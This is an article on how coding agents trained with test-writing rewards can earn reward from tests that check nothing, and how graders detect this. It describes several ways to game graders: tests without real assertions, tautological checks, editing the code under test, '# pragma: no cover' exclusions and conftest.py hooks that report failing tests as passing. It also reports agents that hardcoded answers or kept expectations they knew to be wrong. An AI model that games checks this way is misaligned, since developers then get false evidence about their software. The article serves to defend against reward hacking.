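# Tests that earn test-writing rewards without checking anything, and how to detect them

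## What test-writing rewards measure and what makes a test worthless

Coding agents are language models that use tools to search a codebase, edit its files and run commands. Part of their work is writing tests, and several research groups now train models to do this with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a program called the grader gives each attempt a numerical score, the reward. Graders mostly compute the reward from what happens when the tests run: whether they pass, which lines of code they reach, and whether they fail on a program with a known bug. Developers want tests that fail when the software breaks, but some tests score well on all of these measures without doing that.

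A unit test is a short piece of code that runs another small piece of code, often a single function, and fails if the result is wrong. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, a survey of 95 sources, divide a test into a setup, an input and an oracle, the part that judges the resulting behaviour. The oracle usually consists of assertions, statements that make the test fail when a stated condition is false. Suppose a shop charges 5 for delivery and nothing on orders of 50 or more:

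```python
def fee(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

`assert fee(60) == 0` is enough for a unit test of `fee`. It calls `fee` with the input 60 and fails with an error if the result is anything other than 0. Without the assertion, the test would fail only if `fee` crashed.

A test can accept an incorrect program (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). Liang and colleagues give the example of a function that must return a sorted version of its input without changing the input. A test that checks only the returned list will accept a program that also reorders the caller's data. A test that requires one particular order among items with equal keys will reject a correct program that orders them differently.

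### From a repository task to a training signal

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has 90 test-writing tasks in real open-source projects. The agent receives a testing objective in ordinary language and a script that runs the test suite. It has to find the relevant code, work out the edge cases, add tests to the project and submit a manifest listing every test it added. The grader runs the listed tests twice. They must pass on the intact code and fail once the relevant code is replaced with a stub that does nothing. A language model also judges whether the manifest is accurate and whether the tests cover the behaviours the task called for.

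Other tasks start from a bug report. The prompt in *DPIAgent* (2026), a system for writing tests that reproduce bugs, requires tests that fail in the current repository and pass once the issue is fixed, and it forbids changes to non-test files. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), one model writes both the repair and the test, and the reward combines whether the repair is correct with whether the test detects faulty variants.

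One complete attempt, from the first search to the final submission, is a rollout. To turn rewards into learning, many of these projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several rollouts of the same task and compares them with one another. Each rollout gets an advantage:

advantage = reward of the rollout − mean reward of its group

Training then makes the choices in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. *One Tool Is Enough* (2025), which trains an agent to navigate repositories, uses this difference unchanged. *MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to write unit tests, also divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This changes the size of the update but not its direction.

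So if every rollout in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, sampled eight rollouts per bug report and kept only groups in which the rewards differed. When they started reinforcement learning from the untrained base model, the reward stayed low and erratic. They suggest this was because too many of the model's attempts were invalid or earned the same reward of zero. When they first trained the model on 5,000 example trajectories to teach it the basic workflow, the reward climbed steadily.

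The calculation also doesn't depend on how a rollout earned its reward, so training reinforces an empty test that scores 1 as strongly as a careful test with the same score.

### Four signals on one function

Two genuine test suites for `fee` could differ by one assertion. The first asserts `fee(60) == 0` and `fee(10) == 5`, one case on each side of the threshold. The second also asserts `fee(50) == 0`, which tests the threshold itself.

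The simplest signal is that the tests pass on the reference implementation, the version of the code that the grader treats as correct. Both suites pass. This means that the tests run and their expectations match the behavior of one program, so the check rejects tests with broken syntax or wrong expected values such as `fee(60) == 5`. It doesn't show whether the tests can ever fail, since a test with an empty body also passes. It also assumes that the reference is correct. In the sorting example, if the reference reorders the caller's list, a test that requires this violation would pass. Nor does the check show whether a different correct program would pass the same tests.

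Coverage is the share of lines, or of branches, that run during the tests. Calling `fee(60)` runs the `if` and the first `return`, two of the three body lines, and `fee(10)` runs the third. The first suite therefore reaches 100%, and the extra assertion in the second cannot raise that. Zhu and colleagues point out that line coverage measures which code the tests reach but doesn't guarantee that they check the result. The tool records only which lines ran, so a test that asserts nothing can collect the full coverage reward.

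*TDFlow* (2025), a system in which agents repair code against tests, uses "fail-to-pass" for tests that fail before the reference repair and pass after it. Suppose the buggy version of `fee` has `>` where the correct one has `>=`, so that an order of exactly 50 pays 5. The first suite passes on both versions and earns no reward. The second fails on the buggy version, because `fee(50)` returns 5, and passes on the correct one. This result shows that the tests can distinguish these two programs, but not why the verdict changed or whether the tests would catch other faults. Training on this signal can still have a large effect. Tao and colleagues rewarded a valid submission only if it failed on the buggy code and passed on the repaired code, and gave more reward to tests that also sorted other repair attempts correctly. The share of issues on which their agent produced a fail-to-pass test rose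 from 22.2% to 39.6% with the example trajectories, and to 62.2% with reinforcement learning.

Mutation score replaces the single known bug with many planted ones. A mutant is a copy of the code with one deliberate change, and a test kills it by failing on it:

mutation score = mutants killed by at least one test ÷ all mutants

Five mutants of `fee` are enough to separate the two suites. The table gives what each version returns for the three inputs.

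| Version of `fee` | `fee(60)` | `fee(10)` | `fee(50)` | First suite | Second suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 5 | 0 | passes | passes |
| `>=` becomes `>` | 0 | 5 | 5 | survives | killed |
| `50` becomes `51` | 0 | 5 | 5 | survives | killed |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | 1 | 5 | 1 | killed | killed |
| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | 0 | 6 | 0 | killed | killed |
| `>=` becomes `<` | 5 | 0 | 5 | killed | killed |

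The first suite kills three of five mutants and the second kills all five. One assertion accounts for both extra kills because, for whole-number totals, the first two changes produce the same behaviour. The score doesn't measure whether the tests catch faults that nobody planted, such as a wrong response to a negative total. A kill also doesn't prove that the test reacted to behaviour rather than to an incidental change in the code. The score can also mislead because its denominator can include mutants that no sound test can kill. For example, with whole-number totals, changing `total >= 50` to `total > 49` gives an equivalent mutant, which behaves exactly like the original.

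*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rewards for coding models, groups mutation with line and branch coverage. For test-writing, mutation and coverage need to be separated, because a mutation score depends on whether the tests pass or fail and line coverage does not. The two measures can rank suites in opposite order. The single assertion `fee(50) == 0` covers two of three lines and kills four of five mutants, while the first suite covers every line and kills three.

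What an agent learns from the same work depends on the reward signal. Suppose that in a group of four rollouts, three submit the first suite and one submits the second. Under a coverage reward, all four earn 1, so every advantage is zero and the agent gets no incentive to test the threshold. Under mutation score, the rewards are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 1, with a mean of 0.7, so the advantages are −0.1 for each of the first three and +0.3 for the fourth. With a reward of 1 for fail-to-pass and 0 otherwise, the advantages are −0.25 and +0.75.

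### How a test comes to check nothing

The first suite is incomplete because it does not test the threshold, but it still fails if the shop charges the wrong fee for a large or small order. A degenerate test is worse because it earns reward but would not detect a relevant fault in behaviour, or detects only changes that do not matter.

Such tests can look normal. One task in *SWE Atlas* concerns a function that processes e-mail in the document manager paperless-ngx, and the grader's stub replaces the function's whole body with `return 0`. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tested a mailbox whose messages had all been read already. The correct result is 0 and nothing in the mailbox changes, so all three of the model's assertions also held for the stub. The reference solution used mailboxes that the function should visibly change, such as by marking messages as read or deleting them. Raghavendra and colleagues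 found that weak assertions like these recur among the strongest models' failures on the stub check. Testing `fee` only with 60 would be the same mistake, since a stub that returns 0 would pass.

That was probably a poor choice of scenario and nothing more. Five families of exploit produce degenerate tests more dependably:

- A test with no real assertion calls `fee(60)` and `fee(10)`, perhaps prints the results, and ends.
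- A self-comparison such as `assert fee(60) == fee(60)` is tautological, meaning that it holds whatever fee the function charges.
- A test that mocks the code under test swaps `fee` for a stand-in object (a mock) set to return 0, and then asserts that the stand-in returned 0.
- A test that depends on implementation details might read the source file and assert that it contains the text `total >= 50`, which fails a correct program that has `50 <= total` instead.
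- An agent that edits the code under test can delete the threshold from `fee` and leave only `return 5`, so that one call covers the entire function.

### Three grades of evidence

It is easy to invent a test that cheats a given reward, but agents in training may not find it. The evidence on whether they do comes in three grades of strength.

The strongest evidence comes from training a model on the reward and examining the tests it then writes. *Ockhamareto* (2026) did this and found that rewarding only the whole suite's mutation score did not keep suites short, though this result concerns padding rather than empty tests. With plain GRPO on that score, the trained model killed 18.9% of mutants on one benchmark with an average of 3.43 tests, counting only the first five in each suite. A method that credits the individual tests responsible for the kills reached 49.9% with an average of 2.60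 tests.

Other patterns appear in agents' ordinary output, in tests that were not scored with a test-writing reward. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined the test files that five models wrote while repairing real bugs. Every model wrote more statements that print a value than assertions. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 prints and 5 assertions per solved issue. Between 15% and 20% of assertions, depending on the model, checked only something basic, such as whether a value exists or has the right type. These were temporary files, and printing a value is a sensible way to investigate a bug, so the counts are not evidence of cheating. They matter for training because GRPO can strengthen only behavior that appears in some rollout, and test files that print more than they assert evidently appear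 often.

Other surveys of ordinary output are harder to interpret. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) classed 85.37% of agents' assertions as strong, compared with 88.1% of humans'. That gap is smaller than the 11.58% of agents' assertions that the classifier could not classify. The classifier also relies largely on the assertion's name and never runs the test, so a self-comparison written with `assertEqual` would count as strong. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora, 2026) found that 36% of agents' test-changing commits added mocks, compared with 26% for other authors. Many of those mocks will be legitimate stand-ins for a database or a network service.

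The weakest grade of evidence covers exploits that someone has argued are possible or has constructed by hand, like the five tests of `fee` above. A constructed case proves that the formula would reward the test, which is reason enough to fix the formula, but it doesn't show how often a trained agent would write such a test. Designers often act on this grade of evidence alone. For example, Zhu and colleagues give a small bonus for specific and varied assertions, and they capped it in advance so that a model could not keep increasing its reward by adding more assertions.

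## Keeping the agent from changing the code it is testing

Coverage, fail-to-pass and mutation score all depend on running the agent's tests against some version of the code. An agent that can run shell commands can usually rewrite that code, and if the grader runs the tests against the rewritten version, the score no longer describes the developers' software. The grader has to rule this out before it computes any of these scores.

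Suppose an agent whose task is to test `fee` submits this:

```python
def fee(total):
    return 0

def test_fee():
    assert fee(60) == 0
```

The function's body is now a single line, the test runs it, and coverage is 100%. Mutation testing doesn't help if the grader plants its faults in the agent's version. Of the five changes tried on `fee` earlier, only `return 0` to `return 1` still has anything to act on, and the test kills that mutant. The scores look different once the grader restores the original function:

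| | Agent's version of `fee` | Original `fee` |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | passes | passes |
| Coverage | 1 of 1 body line (100%) | 2 of 3 body lines (67%) |
| Mutants killed | 1 of 1 | 2 of 5 |

In training, this difference determines whether the edit is reinforced or discouraged. In the earlier group of four rollouts graded by mutation score, suppose the fourth submits this edit instead of the better suite. If the grader scores each rollout on the code as that rollout left it, the edit gets the same +0.3 advantage as the better suite did. If the grader scores all four on the original code, the edit's reward drops from 1 to 0.4, which gives it an advantage of −0.15 and each of the other rollouts +0.05.

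### What an agent can change

Some of these edits look like ordinary debugging. An agent writes `assert fee(50) == 5`, sees the test fail, and changes `>=` to `>` in the code so that it passes. Because the expected value was wrong, the edit introduces a bug. *ADAPT* (Haratian, Akar and Tüzün, 2026) describes an agent that writes tests for pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. The agent's prompt forbids edits to existing source and test files, and the paper's stated reason is to keep the agent from repairing the code to satisfy its test.

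Deleting a hard-to-reach branch raises coverage because it reduces the amount of code being counted. The risk of this grows as feedback becomes more precise. Haratian and colleagues require their agent to run every executable line that the pull request changed, and after each valid attempt they show it the text of the lines it missed. An agent that was free to edit the source could remove those lines.

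The agent could also leave the lines in place and stop the coverage tool from counting them. Coverage.py, the standard coverage tool for Python, ignores any line that carries the comment `# pragma: no cover`. If the agent adds that comment after `return 5`, a test that calls only `fee(60)` covers both remaining lines. The function behaves as before, so no test result changes. A filter that allows edits that look harmless could miss this. For example, *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) classes an edit to a Python file as non-semantic if the file's syntax tree, apart from its documentation strings, stays the same. That rule is reasonable for a study of unnecessary edits, but it would also class adding an exclusion comment as non-semantic.

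An agent can get the same result on a larger scale by editing settings files. One entry in the coverage configuration can omit a whole source file from the count, and the test runner's configuration can change which tests run by default. The exclusion comment and the settings edits are hypothetical examples based on how the tools count.

The evidence for global hooks is better. Pytest, a widely used Python test runner, automatically loads files named `conftest.py`, and code in them can skip tests or alter their results. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) lists three known ways to cheat a pytest-based grader, one of which is to use hooks that report failing tests as passing. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes Amazon's service for running isolated agent-training environments, mentions that an earlier agent used a `conftest.py`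 to bypass tests. That agent was repairing code, but the same method would work for an agent that writes tests.

### Replaying the tests on a clean checkout

Telling the agent not to edit the source is worth doing but isn't enough. The *DPIAgent* prompt limits the agent to test files, but the agent still has a general shell, which can write anywhere. In a code-repair example from *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the agent acknowledges a constraint on its edits, then creates a file among the tests anyway. It is safer for the grader to move the tests to a clean checkout (a fresh copy of the repository at a known commit) and discard the agent's working copy.

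1. **Capture the changes.** The grader compares the agent's workspace with its own copy of the starting commit. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, does not trust the repository's own git configuration at this step, because hooks or ignore rules there could hide an edit.

2. **Extract only the permitted test files.** Haratian and colleagues create a new file for the agent beside each test file that the pull request touched, and their verifier looks at nothing else. An allow-list of exact paths like this is safer than a pattern. The sorting rules in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* count `conftest.py` as a test file, along with everything in a `tests` directory. If `fee` lives in `shop.py`, an agent could also add `tests/shop.py` with its own version of the function. Under pytest's default import settings, `from shop import fee` may then load the agent's copy.

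3. **Apply them in a fresh environment.** Yan and colleagues extract a patch against the starting commit and grade it in a separate sandbox built from the same image. They warn that `git reset` and `git clean` do not restore everything. Graders can also leave behind changed packages, home directories, environment variables and running processes, so a sandbox that the service reuses has to pass a comparison with a recorded baseline.

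4. **Run them with the grader's own configuration.** This covers the test command, the coverage settings and any build files. In Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, a study of test-writing on 240 open-source projects, a recorded pytest command blanks the project's default options and sets the patterns for test filenames itself. For C++ projects, the build file in the test directory belongs to the grading system, and the prompt tells agents to leave it alone.

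5. **Reject or ignore every other edit,** and keep a record of what the agent tried to change.

After these steps, the one-line `fee` is gone and its test gets the correct scores of 67% and two out of five. The wrong expectation `fee(50) == 5` fails. The example is also a convenient test of the pipeline, because a score of 100% for the doctored submission means the replay isn't working.

The extra sandbox usually adds little time. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) timed 3,699 training attempts in *LEGO-RL*, a system for training coding agents. On average, setting up the sandbox took 21.6 of an attempt's 920 seconds, so a second one would add about 2%, although the slowest 1% of setups took more than four and a half minutes. The task also remains practical under the restriction. With GPT-5 mini, the agent of Haratian and colleagues produced a fail-to-pass test for 383 of 426 pull requests, even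 though the verifier ignored everything outside the agent's new test files.

Replay leaves one gap, because the grader must run the agent's test code to grade a test. A repair can be graded without pytest. The strict evaluator in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* loads the solution in an isolated process, calls the function directly and compares the outputs. A permitted test file, however, could overwrite `shop.py` on disk while it runs, or end the process with a success code before pytest records a failure. Making the source read-only prevents the overwrite, and requiring a recorded result for every expected test catches the early exit. A test that replaces `fee` with a mock in memory changes no file, so it needs a separate check.

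### How often agents edit what judges them

The available rates come from the reverse task, in which an agent repairs code and is graded by tests, so the shortcut is to edit the tests. In a table of the ways their reward failed during development, Du and colleagues report a rate of 2.4–19.4% for "edits test files" before they added defences. They now withhold the tests until grading and revert any edit to a test path. The table doesn't explain what varies across that range, or whether the percentages are of attempts or tasks. Some of the edits may also have been innocent, since programmers routinely add or update tests when they repair code.

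Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) got much lower numbers in *EvilGenie*, a benchmark that makes cheating easy. They gave agents hard programming problems in a directory that also held the test script and most of the test cases. The agents could edit all of these files, and the researchers flagged any change to them. On 145 problems with clear specifications, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, running 2025 models, never modified or deleted the test files. Google's Gemini CLI modified them in 0.7% of cases and deleted them in 3.4%.

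Those flags were poor evidence of cheating, because every deletion and the single modification came with a correct solution. Gabor and colleagues attribute the deletions to training that taught the model to clean up its own test scripts. Claude Code hardcoded answers to test cases in 2.1% of its attempts, which a detector for file edits can't catch.

This evidence applies to test-writing only by analogy. In both tasks, the agent has an incentive to change whatever stands between it and the reward, which is a reason to expect agents that write tests to edit source files. The rate could well be higher for test-writing, since coding agents spend much of their training editing source files and a failing test is normally a reason to do so. It could also be lower, because an instruction to write tests gives no reason to edit a source file. Nobody appears to have published the rate for test-writing.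 Measuring it should be easy, because the graders in several test-writing studies already have access to the agent's changes and would only need to count the runs that broke the rule.

### Refusing the submission or dropping the edit

Pasternak and colleagues warn the agent in the prompt that an edit under `src/` invalidates the run. Haratian and colleagues ignore such edits and judge only the tests. Either policy stops a doctored `fee` from earning a false 100%, but the agent learns different things from each in training.

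Dropping the agent's source edits, rather than refusing the whole submission, avoids penalizing accidents. An agent may leave a debugging print in `fee` or run a formatter over the whole project and still write good tests. A zero for that work is hard to justify, and the Gemini deletions suggest that agents do make edits like these to tidy up. Refusal can also slow learning early in training. If most rollouts touch a source file, most earn zero, and the model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are identical.

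Dropping the agent's source edits doesn't penalize the agent for making them. GRPO credits a rollout as a whole, so if an agent tampers with the source and also writes above-average tests, training reinforces the tampering along with the tests. The tampering could persist or even become more common without affecting a score.

A sensible compromise is to discard ordinary edits, log them all, and refuse only those with no innocent explanation, such as a hook that turns failures into passes. The detector in *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent, likewise records attempts to weaken a graded test even when they have no effect, and *sudo L7* flags altered system packages and git settings that rewrite diffs. If the number of logged edits rises during training, someone should look at the rollouts even though the rewards are still sound. Tao and colleagues prevent some of these edits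 by giving their test-writing and repair agents separate write permissions.

Neither policy helps an agent that finds a real bug. In one run, Pasternak and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex write tests for a geometry library whose formula for the area of a circle gave 2πr² instead of πr². The agent noticed the error while reasoning. But it could not edit the source and the whole suite had to pass, so it asserted that a circle of radius 2 has an area of 8π, twice the true value. In 75 of 675 runs (11.1%), Codex left in expectations that preserved a known error, accepted incidental output or no longer checked the intended property. A ban on source edits therefore works better if the agent can report suspected bugs outside the scored tests. In a revised prompt, Pasternak and colleagues also tell the agent not to encode behaviour that conflicts with an explicit contract just to make the suite pass.

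An agent may also have legitimate reasons to change things outside the test files. Some of these changes are just setup, and a grader can make them unnecessary. Pasternak and colleagues set up their C++ build to compile and register every new test file automatically, so an agent never has to edit the build configuration to get its tests to run.

Keeping the agent from changing the code is harder when the code is difficult to test as written. Suppose `fee` waived the charge on public holidays and read today's date from the system clock. A developer would probably add a date parameter so that tests could choose the day, but any test that uses the new parameter would fail on a clean checkout, which lacks that parameter. The test can instead replace the clock while it runs, which is a proper use of a mock. Alternatively, the project can make the change a separate task. One agent restructures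 the code, the grader checks the result against the existing tests, and the new version becomes the reference before any agent earns a reward for testing it. This check can miss errors that the existing tests don't cover. If no test uses an order of exactly 50, a restructuring that changes `>=` to `>` will pass, and the next agent's tests will have to match the changed behavior.

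## Rejecting tests that assert nothing or compare a value with itself

Replaying the tests on a clean checkout ensures that they run against the developers' code, but they may still check nothing about it. Each of the eight tests below calls `fee(60)` and `fee(10)`, passes on the original function and reaches 100% coverage. None of them kills any of the five mutants.

```python
from unittest.mock import Mock
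from shop import fee

def test_no_assertion():
    fee(60)
    fee(10)

def test_constant():
    fee(60)
    fee(10)
    assert True

def test_self_comparison():
    assert fee(60) == fee(60)
    assert fee(10) == fee(10)

def test_computed_expectation():
    expected = [fee(60), fee(10)]
    assert [fee(60), fee(10)] == expected

def test_existence_and_type():
    assert fee(60) is not None
    assert isinstance(fee(10), int)

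def test_unreached_assertion():
    charges = {60: fee(60), 10: fee(10)}
    for total, charge in charges.items():
        if total == 50:
            assert charge == 0

def test_swallowed_failure():
    try:
        assert [fee(60), fee(10)] == [0, 5]
    except Exception:
        pass

def test_misnamed_mock_check():
    receipt = Mock()
    receipt.add(fee(60))
    receipt.add(fee(10))
    receipt.add.was_called_with(5)
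```

`test_computed_expectation` gets its expected values by calling `fee`, so a bug changes both sides of the comparison and they still match. If an agent instead runs `fee(60)`, gets 0 and writes `assert fee(60) == 0`, the expected value stays 0 when the code changes, and the test kills two of the five mutants. But if the code was already wrong, copying its output can make the test expect a wrong value, as with the faulty circle formula that Codex's tests preserved.

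`test_existence_and_type` is weak because it passes when `fee` returns any whole number. It isn't tautological, though, because it fails if `fee` returns nothing or text, so it would be useful if the bug were a missing `return`.

`test_unreached_assertion` appears to test the threshold, but the dictionary contains no order of 50, so the assertion never runs. `test_swallowed_failure` has the right expected values, but its `except` clause catches the exception that a failed assertion raises, so the test continues.

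`test_misnamed_mock_check` passes because a Python mock accepts almost any method name. The test calls `was_called_with` instead of the real method, `assert_called_with`, so the mock creates the missing method and the call checks nothing. Recent versions of Python raise an error for a few common mistakes, such as `called_with`, but not for this one. On an ordinary test class, a made-up method such as `self.assertIsLess` raises an error, so the test fails on the reference implementation and earns no reward.

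### Why a coverage reward favours tests without assertions

Suppose the reward is the coverage percentage if the tests pass on the reference implementation and 0 otherwise. All eight tests then earn the maximum, and so does the careful three-assertion suite from earlier.

Training can even favor tests without assertions, because under this reward an assertion can only add a chance of failing. Take a group of four rollouts that all cover every line. Two contain correct assertions, one asserts `fee(50) == 5` and fails on the reference, and one asserts nothing. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.75. The rollout without assertions gets an advantage of +0.25, while the three with assertions average −0.08. As long as the agent sometimes gets an expected value wrong, this reward pushes it towards tests without assertions. This constructed example shows the direction of the pressure,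 not how quickly a real agent would change.

A similar pressure arises without any training when a model repairs its own failing tests. Liang and colleagues describe research on a "self-repair trap", in which repeated repair can favour assertions that are easier to pass. For example, after `assert fee(50) == 5` fails, the model can work out the correct fee or switch to the weaker `assert fee(50) is not None`.

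*Ockhamareto* gives coverage no weight in its reward because, the paper warns, rewarding it invites assertions like `f(x) is not None`, which run a line without checking what it does. The paper also describes coverage as strictly weaker than mutation score. This is a design argument. None of the paper's five research questions compares models trained with and without a coverage reward, so the paper doesn't show how often an agent would exploit one.

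The results suggest that leaving coverage out of the reward does little harm. On the paper's main benchmark, statement coverage rose from 21.6% for the untrained model to 63.1% after training with *Ockhamareto*, although the reward didn't measure it. That makes sense, since a test can't detect a fault in a line it doesn't run.

### Filtering by syntax

The cheapest defence is to parse the test file into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the code, and look for assertions without running anything. A minimal filter for Python takes a few lines:

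```python
import ast

def has_real_assertion(test):        # test is one function's syntax tree
    for node in ast.walk(test):
        if not isinstance(node, ast.Assert):
            continue
        check = node.test
        if isinstance(check, ast.Constant):
            continue                 # assert True
        if (isinstance(check, ast.Compare) and
                ast.dump(check.left) == ast.dump(check.comparators[0])):
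            continue                 # fee(60) == fee(60)
        return True
    return False
```

The function ignores assertions of a constant and comparisons whose two sides are identical, and rejects a test if no other assertion remains. It rejects four of the eight tests. One has no assertion, one asserts a constant, one compares a value with itself, and one uses a misnamed mock check. A real filter would also need to recognise the assertion methods of the project's test framework, including those for expected exceptions.

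More rules would catch more of the eight. A filter can flag `is not None`, type checks, and any `except` clause that ignores a failure. It can also trace `expected` back to the line where the test called `fee`. But an agent can move that call into a helper function, or the helper into another file, and each rule covers only the variants its author thought of. These gaps matter more in training than in code review. If `fee(60) == fee(60)` stops earning reward and `fee(60) == fee(30 + 30)` still does, training will reinforce the second version whenever the agent writes it.

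Syntax filters also reject good tests. One kind has no assertion because it checks only that a call doesn't crash. If `fee(0)` used to raise an error, a test that just calls `fee(0)` is a sound regression test. Another kind keeps its assertions in a helper:

```python
def check(total, expected):
    assert fee(total) == expected

def test_fee():
    check(60, 0)
    check(10, 5)
```

The filter above looks only inside `test_fee`, so it finds no assertion. Following calls to helpers in the same file fixes this case, but not cases where the helper is imported from elsewhere. A self-comparison can also be legitimate. If a function must return the same discount code for the same seed, the natural test is to call it twice with one seed and compare the results.

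### Test smells and an early attempt to reward their absence

Programmers call signs of poor test design "test smells" and have built static detectors for them. JNose, for example, checks Java tests for 21 kinds. Catalogues of smells include some of the problems above, such as empty tests and assertions inside conditional logic, but many entries concern readability. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) points out that a test with smells may still detect faults reliably.

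A reward that penalized every smell would penalize the wrong tests. `assert fee(60) == 0` contains an unexplained number, which is the smell "Magic Number Test". Three assertions in a row without messages are "Assertion Roulette", because it's unclear which one failed. The careful suite for `fee` would be penalized for both smells, while a test that only calls the function would avoid them.

*Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation* (Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues, 2023) used a few of these checks as a training reward. The work predates today's coding agents. Its model, a version of OpenAI's Codex, wrote one C# test at a time and could not run anything. Before this training, about 31% of the model's tests had no assertion.

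In the simplest version, a test earned −1 if its syntax was invalid, 0 if it was valid but lacked the desired property, and 1 if it had the property. The properties included containing an assertion, calling the method under test, and avoiding conditional logic. A second model learned to predict these scores, and the test-writing model was trained with the predictions as rewards. When training rewarded a single property, the share of tests with an assertion rose to as much as 92.8%.

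The model rewarded for calling the method under test wrote more assertions than the model rewarded for writing them. Steenhoek and colleagues suggest this is because programmers often write the call inside the assertion, so rewarding one also encourages the other.

When Steenhoek and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a model without first fine-tuning it, the model drifted into repeating assertions or comments, or writing empty tests. Empty tests made up only 0.34% of the model's original output, so training can amplify a degenerate form even if it starts out rare. A reward for avoiding conditional logic may have contributed, since an empty test contains none and earns full marks. The researchers stabilized training by first fine-tuning the model on good tests, and by choosing the saved version that scored best across all the properties, not just the one in the reward.

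The study measured only the form of the tests and left passing rates and coverage to future work. A C# test containing `Assert.IsTrue(true)` would have satisfied its assertion check. The results therefore show that a static reward can make assertions more common, but not whether the extra assertions would detect any faults.

### How often agents write weak assertions

Three studies from 2026 count missing or weak assertions in agents' ordinary output, and their headline figures differ widely. All three rely on static classifiers, so the weaknesses of syntax filters affect their results too.

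In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) classified 86,156 changes to test files in agents' pull requests and found weak or no assertions in 80.2% of them. The assertions they classed as weak include checks that a value exists, checks of a bare true-or-false result, and checks that only confirm a mock was called.

But the classifier used only the lines that a pull request added. If an agent adds one line of setup to a file full of good assertions, the change counts as having no assertions. Files that the agents created are a fairer sample, and the share of those with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data end in July 2025, which makes them old for coding agents.

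Milanese and colleagues used a newer, larger dataset and examined individual test methods rather than file changes. They compared merged pull requests from 391 Java projects, some written with a coding agent and some without detectable agent involvement. Of the test methods added with an agent's help, 6.4% had no assertion, mock verification or expected exception, compared with 10.6% of those added by human authors.

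Part of that difference may come from helpers, because the classifier didn't count assertions inside them and human-written tests called them more often (24.8% against 20.6%). Developers had accepted all of these pull requests, so the figures may understate how often agents write such tests before review.

The July 2026 study by Jhanglani and colleagues compared the strength of assertions in Python. It used complete test files from pull requests, 24,941 by humans and an equally large random sample of the 179,732 by agents. A name-based classifier counted checks of existence, type, membership or simple truth as weak, and checks of specific values, numerical comparisons or expected exceptions as strong. It counted `assertTrue` as strong when the argument was a comparison or function call, and weak when it was just a variable.

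By this measure, 14.63% of agents' assertions were weak, compared with 11.92% of humans'. The classifier did not recognise a further 11.58% of agents' assertions and 1.46% of humans'. Jhanglani and colleagues interpret this second gap as a sign that agents often use assertion methods that are misspelled or don't exist.

That reading is doubtful because, besides misspellings, the unrecognised category includes a project's own assertion helpers and the plain `assert` statement, which is the normal way to write a check in pytest. An agent that wrote `assert fee(60) == 0` could have added to the 11.58%. The paper acknowledges that the classifier's failure to parse pytest-style assertions invalidates a direct comparison between the groups. The classifier found assertions in only 7% of the human files and 16% of the sampled agent files, which suggests that it missed many.

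The gap between agents and humans in weak assertions is also uncertain. The weak and strong shares add up to 100%, so they leave out the unrecognised assertions. If the unrecognised percentages are shares of all assertions, between 12.9% and 24.5% of agents' assertions were weak, depending on how many of the unrecognised ones were weak. The same calculation for humans gives 11.7% to 13.2%. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the data which group writes more weak assertions.

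None of these agents was rewarded for its tests, but the counts show that both agents and humans write tests without assertions in ordinary work.

### Checking whether an assertion depends on the code

Running the tests gives better information than reading them. One approach, checked coverage, counts a line only if it influenced an assertion. The tool starts from each assertion that ran and traces the execution backwards to find the lines that affected its values. For `assert fee(60) == 0`, these are the `if` line, which chose the branch, and `return 0`, which supplied the value. A test with no assertion has zero checked coverage because the tool has nothing to trace back from.

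Banik and colleagues cite earlier research in which ordinary coverage, the share of code that tests run, exceeded the share that they check by up to 51 percentage points in mature test suites.

Checked coverage still gives full credit to `fee(60) == fee(60)`, even though no return value could make it fail, because the lines that compute the fee influence the assertion. `fee(60) is not None` gets credit for the same reason.

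A more direct approach is to remove the function's behaviour and see whether any test fails. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016) introduced this idea, and researchers call a method pseudo-tested if the tests run it but still pass when its whole body is gone. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, give a procedure:

1. Find the methods that the tests run, leaving out trivial ones such as those that only return a stored value.
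2. Delete the body of one method. If it has to return something, substitute fixed values of the right type, such as 0 and 1 for a whole number, or true and false for a Boolean.
3. Run the tests on each version separately.
4. If no test fails on any version, mark the method as pseudo-tested.

For `fee`, the check runs the tests once with the function's whole body replaced by `return 0` and once with `return 1`. All eight tests at the start of this section pass both times, so the check detects all of them. The table compares the check with the syntax filter and checked coverage, and adds two other tests.

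| Test | Syntax filter | Lines checked | Fails on a replaced body |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assertion | rejects | 0 of 3 | no |
| `assert True` | rejects | 0 of 3 | no |
| Self-comparison | rejects | 3 of 3 | no |
| Computed expectation | accepts | 3 of 3 | no |
| Existence and type | accepts | 3 of 3 | no |
| Unreached assertion | accepts | 0 of 3 | no |
| Swallowed failure | accepts | 3 of 3 | no |
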